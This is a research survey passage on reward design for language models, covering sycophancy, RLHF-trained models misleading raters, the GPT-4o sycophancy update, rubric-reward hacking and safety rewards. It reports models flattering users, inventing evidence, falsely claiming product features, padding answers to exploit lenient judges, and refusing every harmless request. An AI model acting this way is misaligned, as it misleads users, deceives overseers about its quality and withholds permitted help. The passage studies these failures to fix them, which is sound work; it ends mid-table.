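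Training can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average than agreeing answers. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the remaining tenth, which are especially charming, score 2. With a strong penalty (β = 1), training reduces agreement from 30% to about 21%. With a weaker one (β = 0.25), it raises agreement to about 70%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are charming ones. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the problem.

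Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy rising above the starting model's level. They define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, so someone would presumably have to identify the prompts that contain a false belief. Penalising agreement on every prompt would also discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right.

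### Can they see errors?

Raters can reward accuracy only if they can recognise it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when accuracy is hard to recognise. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the models' work from before and after reward training for correctness. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

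| Task and reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model fitted to general chat comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

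Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. According to the raters' feedback, the trained models selected evidence from the stories or invented it. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the raters thought of and were also harder to read.

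Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 89% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored the arguments without seeing any of the story. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to argue convincingly, though it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

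Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both networks the full stories, using a newer language model and asking it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two tasks. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original researchers replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check everything either.

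The experiment is good evidence of what happens when the reward can't detect errors, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The programming reward was a pair of simple tests, which the researchers chose because their pilot raters mostly wrote simple tests. It therefore only imitates a reward learned from people.

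### Do they judge consequences or first impressions?

A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. The customer might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. They counted the customer's benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

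During training, a large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. For one assistant, it compared them right after deciding what to buy. For the other, it first learned whether the purchase met its requirement. Two hundred people then tried the trained assistants and rated them before and after learning the outcome.

| Result with human customers | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained on judgements with hindsight |
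|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with the two assistants at first, though one was doing more harm than good. Its immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much customers benefited. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, which pleases customers who haven't yet seen the product.

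Hindsight removes the incentive because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claims about the product. But it requires outcomes that someone can simulate, which is easy for screen resolution and much harder for career advice, where the results may take years and have many causes. A language model supplied all the feedback in training, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters would have taught the first assistant the same habit. The human customers' ratings do show, though, that human raters would have had trouble preventing it.

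### When people want different things

Even careful raters who know all the consequences may disagree, because an answer can be good for some people and useless to others. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 5 from B and nothing from A. If each user chooses the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60% of comparisons and its score is higher by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. But the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 2 for B.

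Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but may leave low-income students much worse off.

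The result depends on how consistently people choose. Suppose a user picks A with probability σ(κ × (benefit of A − benefit of B)), where κ measures consistency. With κ = 1, users who gain 1 from A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who gain 5 from B almost always choose B. A then wins only 44% of all comparisons, so B correctly gets the higher score. With κ = 2, A wins 53% and again gets the higher score. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel, and this information disappears as their choices become more reliable.

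With more than two answers, the fitted scores need not follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their average share of wins against the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The model scores B highest because B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, even though most people prefer A to B.

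| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B and A would win if C were removed. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people always choose what benefits them more, no method can recover the order of average benefits in every case, however many comparisons it has. They add that voters under the Borda count can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, which gives raters with an agenda a way to influence the reward model.

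Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the average benefit of the best policy divided by the average benefit of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and people choose with consistency κ as above. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

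(κ ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−κ) ÷ (1 − e^−κ).

This is about 1.08 for κ = 1 and 2.5 for κ = 5, and approaches κ ÷ 2 for large κ. The proof uses a small minority that gains 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, and a majority that gains a tiny amount from every answer except the special one. The groups can be sized so that every comparison splits 50–50, which makes it impossible to tell from the data which answer is special. With κ = 5, the special answer still has 2.5 times the average benefit of any other. This is possible because the logistic curve flattens out, so a large gain affects the probability of a choice less than in proportion to its size.

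Ordinary RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its worst-case distortion is at least about κ for large κ and at most of order κ². With a constraint, it can grow exponentially with κ. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, most comparisons involve one popular answer that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but fits the rarer ones between the remaining answers less well. The constraint then forces the policy to choose among the remaining answers, whose scores are the least reliable.

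One proposed remedy is Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't assign each answer a single score. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in direct comparisons. In the table above, A beats both other answers, so the method would choose A whether or not C is included. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method always achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL constraint. But it can't recover information that the comparisons lack, so it would also choose A in the 60–40 example with perfectly consistent users.

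A policy can also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, and prove that it matches the limit for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the KL constraint allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they reduced the distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08. If knowing a user's groups doesn't help predict their preferences, the old limit still applies. There is nothing wrong with giving people the coffee they like, but on a question of fact, the same method could learn to tell each group what it already believes.

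Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest recording the disagreement between raters instead. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can then train on a low point in that range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 13.4% for their model when it used the low point. On ordinary requests, agreement with raters about which answer was more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Developers who know whether each rater judged helpfulness or harmlessness can avoid this particular mixture by training a separate reward model for each.

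These proposals mostly treat average benefit as the ideal, which is open to question. In the Pell Grant example, giving more weight to people with strong preferences helps students who need the money, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous in other settings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

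OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI considers the thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy but have not been shown to be its only cause.

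OpenAI's automated evaluations before release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Such a trial can't easily reveal that a model has become sycophantic, because greater approval counts as success. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release.

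In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Liang and colleagues had found much the same weakness with the shopping assistant. OpenAI also acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

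The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies that rewards based on approval can go wrong in practice, but the approval in question came from users. Chandna and colleagues distinguish feedback from users, who judge replies to their own messages, from feedback from paid annotators. A user has a personal stake in being told that a plan is brilliant, whereas an annotator reading someone else's conversation has less reason to feel flattered and may have written guidelines to follow. Older comparison data show that agreeable answers can sway annotators too, but we cannot tell from the GPT-4o case how far their judgements would have moved the model in the same direction.

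## Rewards from written criteria applied by a model

A rubric reward scores an answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria the answer meets, given the prompt, the answer and the rubric. A program then adds up the results. Developers who train a reward model on comparisons don't have to state what makes an answer good, but the standard that the model learns is hidden in its parameters. Like rubric rewards, verifiable rewards use explicit criteria, but a program applies them, so they can only cover what a program can test. A judge can decide whether an answer explains why an injury gets rarer with age, though it may decide wrongly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of rubric rewards to education, where rubrics turn a marker's implicit standards into ones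 that other markers can reproduce.

### A rubric for a medical question

Suppose a parent asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation usually caused by pulling a small child's arm. Answer A says that it mostly affects children between 1 and 4 and is much rarer after 5. Answer B says the same, adds that young children have looser ligaments, and advises the parent to treat the injury by pulling hard on the arm. A developer has written four criteria, giving a negative weight to any that describes something undesirable.

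| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that it is much less common after age 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Links the risk to looser ligaments in young children | 2 | No | Yes |
| Gives treatment advice that nobody asked for | −1 | No | Yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. With g = 1 for a yes and g = 0 for a no, the reward is

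R = (Σ w g over positive weights + Σ |w| (1 − g) over negative weights) ÷ Σ |w|.

The weights add up to 11 in absolute value. Answer A gets (5 + 3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 11 = 0.82, and answer B gets (5 + 3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 11 = 0.91. B scores higher even though its advice could injure a child, because the rubric deducts only one point for unrequested advice and has no criterion on whether the advice is correct. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so the fault is in the rubric. If the judge had credited A with an explanation about ligaments that A never gave, the error would have been in the judging instead. Training can exploit both flaws in the rubric and errors in the judging.

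The wording of a criterion affects how much subject knowledge the judge needs. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" with a criterion that asks for a scientifically accurate explanation. A judge can apply the first by reading the answer, but needs knowledge of the science to apply the second.

### Who writes the criteria

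Experts write the most trusted rubrics. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Hiring experts is too expensive for most training sets, so developers usually have a language model write a rubric for each prompt, sometimes by having it compare a strong answer with a weak one.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints in full a real rubric for the question about nursemaid's elbow, taken from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. Several of its 16 criteria resemble the ones above, but others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two more ask for a brief answer without irrelevant detail. A model can meet most of these by adding headings and stock phrases.

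Some questions, such as "explain machine learning", are too broad for a good rubric, because nobody can list everything a good answer might contain and the criteria end up vague. Zhang and colleagues found that a model told to narrow such questions tended to add references to documents that didn't exist, so the rubrics mostly tested whether the answer was a refusal. They instead extracted key points from several strong models' answers and built a self-contained scenario around one or two of them. Training on the rewritten questions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality, from 71.0 to 76.5, whereas rubric training on the original questions lowered it to 68.6.

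Developers can also combine criteria written for each prompt with general criteria for all prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of a shopping assistant, the helpfulness score was 58.7 with general criteria alone, 67.6 with criteria written for each prompt, and 67.8 with both. The general criteria still helped, because without them the assistant recommended duplicates and made up product identifiers.

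### Adding program checks and an overall score

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores between 0 and 1. The rubric score s_r gives full, half or no credit for each criterion. The code score s_c is the share of explicit constraints, such as a word limit, that pass a program's check. The overall score s_g is the judge's general mark out of ten, divided by ten. The reward is

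R = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) ÷ (2 + α),

where α sets the weight of the overall score. With s_r = 0.8, s_c = 0.5, s_g = 0.7 and α = 1, the reward is 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67. If the prompt has no checkable constraints, s_c drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. GPT-5 writes the rubrics, and another model writes the checks. Both are finished before training starts, so every answer to a prompt faces the same standard.

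Weng and colleagues tested the parts separately, both for picking the best of several existing answers and for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Before this training, the model averaged 40.3 on three benchmarks.

| Reward | Score for picking better answers | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall score and program checks | 85.1 | 49.9 |

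The overall score helped a lot in ranking existing answers but barely helped in training, while the reverse was true of the program checks. Two of the three training benchmarks test explicit constraints, which favours the checks. Still, how much each part of the reward helped in ranking was a poor guide to how much it helped in training.

### What stronger judges make of the same answers

A training run may need millions of judgements, so developers are tempted to use a weaker model that costs less to run as the judge. Several 2026 studies measured the effect by having stronger judges grade the same answers against the same criteria, so any disagreement must come from the judging, not the criteria.

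Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions from RubricHub, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected.

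| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the credit the model gained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge was unearned. The share of unearned credit rose similarly when the medical run was repeated with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Some of this rise may be statistical, because chance errors by the judge make up a larger share of new credit once real progress slows. But scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, also fell with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, from a peak of 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

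In 36% of the judges' errors, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

Yang and colleagues found a similar divergence on prompts and rubrics that the model had not trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the same answers. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72%, Sonnet's had fallen back, and the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On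 science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Earlier work had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

The gap between the two scores comes from GPT-4o-mini's leniency. At step 600, it accepted more than 40% of all criteria when Sonnet rejected them, and rejected at most 3% that Sonnet accepted. The reason Sonnet's score fell is less clear. The trained model may have learned to exploit the judge's errors, the generic criteria in its training rubrics, or both, and the study did not separate these. In the science run, every answer late in training also hit the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain some of the fall.

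Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding a fault to the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It exploited features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Training on the ordinary score alone raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A bonus this large is artificial, but the experiment shows that a fault in the judge can by itself make a model worse than it was before training.

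### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric by asking the panel of three judges to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. They used the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, so that judging errors would matter less. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when not using it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

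The likely reason is the same as in the nursemaid's elbow example, where 10 of the 11 points reward including something. In RubricHub, criteria that reward inclusion carry 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with different weights.

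Their results show roughly how much of the loss in quality came from the judge and how much from the rubric. On medical questions, overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was, so the better judge avoided 58% of the loss. On science questions, the loss shrank from 1.65 to 0.31 points, a reduction of 81%. Most of the remaining loss presumably comes from the rubric, although GPT-OSS-120B's own errors must account for some of it.

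The rubric's share also depends on the panel's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions made conciseness one of five qualities to score and told the judges to count false claims. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions and then tried a different set. With the change, the share of comparisons that one of its trained models won against the original model rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. A judge without a rubric still applies criteria from its instructions and its training.

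### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase or template that satisfies one generic criterion should then no longer earn a reward every time. On average, each criterion keeps its relative influence, so any benefit has to come from the added noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

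The table gives Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

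Nearly all these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped, and the runs averaged 23.1%, no better than using all the criteria. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, though the science gains at 8B are more convincing. On the medical task at 8B, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than keeping them all.

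Many rubrics contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%. This improved the average score by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain came from the 4B medical setting, where independent dropping scored 1.1 points higher in the other pair of runs.

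Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. The best medical score was 31.2% without it and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from it. Finding that moment normally requires a stronger judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that doesn't need one. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much the model's probability of producing those answers falls when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to give such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

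### Counting unnecessary and false sentences

A rubric score mostly measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. To decide what is necessary, the judge matches sentences to criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which it splits equally among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns less per sentence. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The reward combines precision P and recall C as

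R = (1 + β²) P C ÷ (β² P + C),

where a β above 1 favours recall. With β = 1, a padded answer with C = 0.9 and P = 0.3 scores 0.45, while a tighter one with 0.7 for both scores 0.7.

Ryu and colleagues compared this with other rewards on RubricHub's medical questions, using GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. The win rate is measured against the original model, without a rubric.

| Model or reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Average length |
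|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric extended during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Precision and recall, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding two general criteria about necessity and correctness hardly helped, perhaps because they were only two among dozens. Counting every sentence in the score worked much better but lowered recall by about three points. For science questions, with β = 1.25, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%, but recall on a separate benchmark fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

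The method relies even more on the judge than an ordinary rubric does. The training judge's verdicts on whether a sentence was necessary correlated at only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for its verdicts on correctness. The credit system may also matter less than the main results suggest. Simply asking the judge which sentences were necessary gave a win rate of 44.0% under the original evaluation instructions, but 84.6% under the alternative ones, close to the credit system's 84.8%.

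### Changing the rubric

Another approach is to add criteria as the model finds ways round the existing ones. OnlineRubrics, an earlier method that Ryu and colleagues reran for their comparison, does this at every step by comparing the current model's answers with those of a control model. It had the highest recall in the table but still lost almost 90% of comparisons with the original model. Comparing answers seems to have mainly added criteria for what an answer should include. Ryu and colleagues also tried updating the criteria for precision at every step, but this did worse than writing them once before training, with a win rate of 14.3% against 20.7%. These results come from one set of experiments by researchers proposing a rival method, so they are weak evidence against changing rubrics during training in general.

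Developers can also look for loopholes before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write bad answers that get full marks, then to repair the rubric so that it catches them, for up to seven rounds. One initial rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the model added a check. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. When the model wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so the search for loopholes accounts for much of the gain. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. A few rounds of repair can remove the easiest loopholes, but they can't anticipate everything that a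 model may discover over hundreds of training steps.

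## Rewards for safety and how they are combined with rewards for helpfulness

Developers can assume that a model should try to solve a mathematics problem, but for a request that might be dangerous, they first have to decide how much the model should help. That depends on who is asking, for what purpose, and how much detail the answer gives. A model can also score well on safety easily by refusing, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. Harmful answers are rare in ordinary samples, so training includes few of them unless developers deliberately collect dangerous prompts.

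*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained on annotators' safety comparisons. The model refused every harmless request in the test set but had a "perfect" score on safety. The comparisons contained too few low-ranked refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing a harmless request is bad. Developers therefore measure how often a model refuses requests it should answer, called over-refusal, as well as how often it gives harmful answers.

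Some requests may have either an innocent or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might need this information. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned when to refuse, answered in full and recommended components. When the researchers reworded the request to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused, although both versions asked for the same information.

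### A separate reward model for harm

If raters give one overall verdict on each pair of answers, the reward model can't tell whether an answer lost because it was dangerous or because it was dull. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two. One network, the reward model, learns from comparisons of helpfulness, and another, the cost model, learns from comparisons of harmfulness. Raters also label each answer safe or unsafe. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss as

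−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ c(x, y₂)),

where c is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is 1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

The labels also determine the constant that comparisons leave open for each prompt. A cost of zero then marks the border between safe and unsafe on every prompt, so developers can set a limit on the average cost.

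How well that border is drawn depends on the raters' judgement. Mu and colleagues found that when ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. A company may also have to collect the labels again when it changes its policy.

### Principles instead of human labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used no human labels for harm. The developers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, which a language model used to criticise and revise its own answers. A language model then provided the feedback for reward training. Anthropic wanted the model to give fewer evasive answers and to explain its objections to harmful requests. Developers could now change the objective without collecting new human labels, and anyone could read the principles.

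Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. A company that runs a chatbot usually wants to specify which requests the model should refuse and in what tone. A general principle covers cases nobody listed, but two careful readers could draw opposite conclusions from it about the fireworks request.

### Rules about how to refuse

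Mu and colleagues propose rule-based rewards, which replace the general principle with many small yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contains a short apology, a statement that the model can't comply, or criticism of the user. The developers' policy assigns each type of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's feelings, or compliance. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, a plain apology ranks above a lecture, which ranks above the forbidden content.

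A language model estimates the probability of a yes to each question. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ φᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φᵢ are mostly these probabilities, and the wᵢ are weights. A program fits the weights to sets of model-written answers whose correct order follows from the policy, by minimising

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer)).

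The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model scores bomb instructions at 2 and a polite refusal at 0, the rules must score the refusal at least 3 higher than the instructions. Each type of response has about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People wrote the policy and labelled 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the questions.

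The table compares three large models trained with different rewards. Human evaluators judged the answers for the first two columns. For the third, an automated grader judged answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | WildChat answers without unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
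| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarise the first two columns by their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for the human comparisons and 95.8 for helpfulness alone. Nearly a third of the helpfulness-only model's WildChat answers were unsafe, yet it scores higher than the model trained on human comparisons. The F1 score treats an unnecessary refusal and a dangerous answer as equally bad. On WildChat, 4.0% of answers were unsafe with the rules and 0.2% with the human comparisons, so a developer who worries mainly about severe harm might reasonably prefer the model trained on human comparisons. The automated grader uses the same questions as the training reward, but two independent classifiers ranked the three models in the same order.

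The rules can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. When the researchers added them to the reward model trained on human safety comparisons, over-refusals by a medium-sized model fell by 16%. But the grader has to be capable. The largest grader answered the yes-or-no questions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

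### From refusals to the content of answers

OpenAI's next method, deliberative alignment, trained o1 and o3 to reason about a written policy before answering. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers first attach the relevant policy to each prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. A judge that can see the policy removes unsafe answers. The developers then fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn the policy and how to apply it. In the reward stage, the score depends on whether the model was right to refuse.

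Scoring the decision to refuse makes a lot depend on how the model reads the user's intent, as the fireworks example shows. Safe-completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, keep the reasoning about policy but score the content of the final answer. One reward model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or clear violation and intermediate values for minor ones. Another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. It counts both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The reward is

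R = h × s.

With invented scores, three answers to the fireworks request might compare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the complete firing circuit | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
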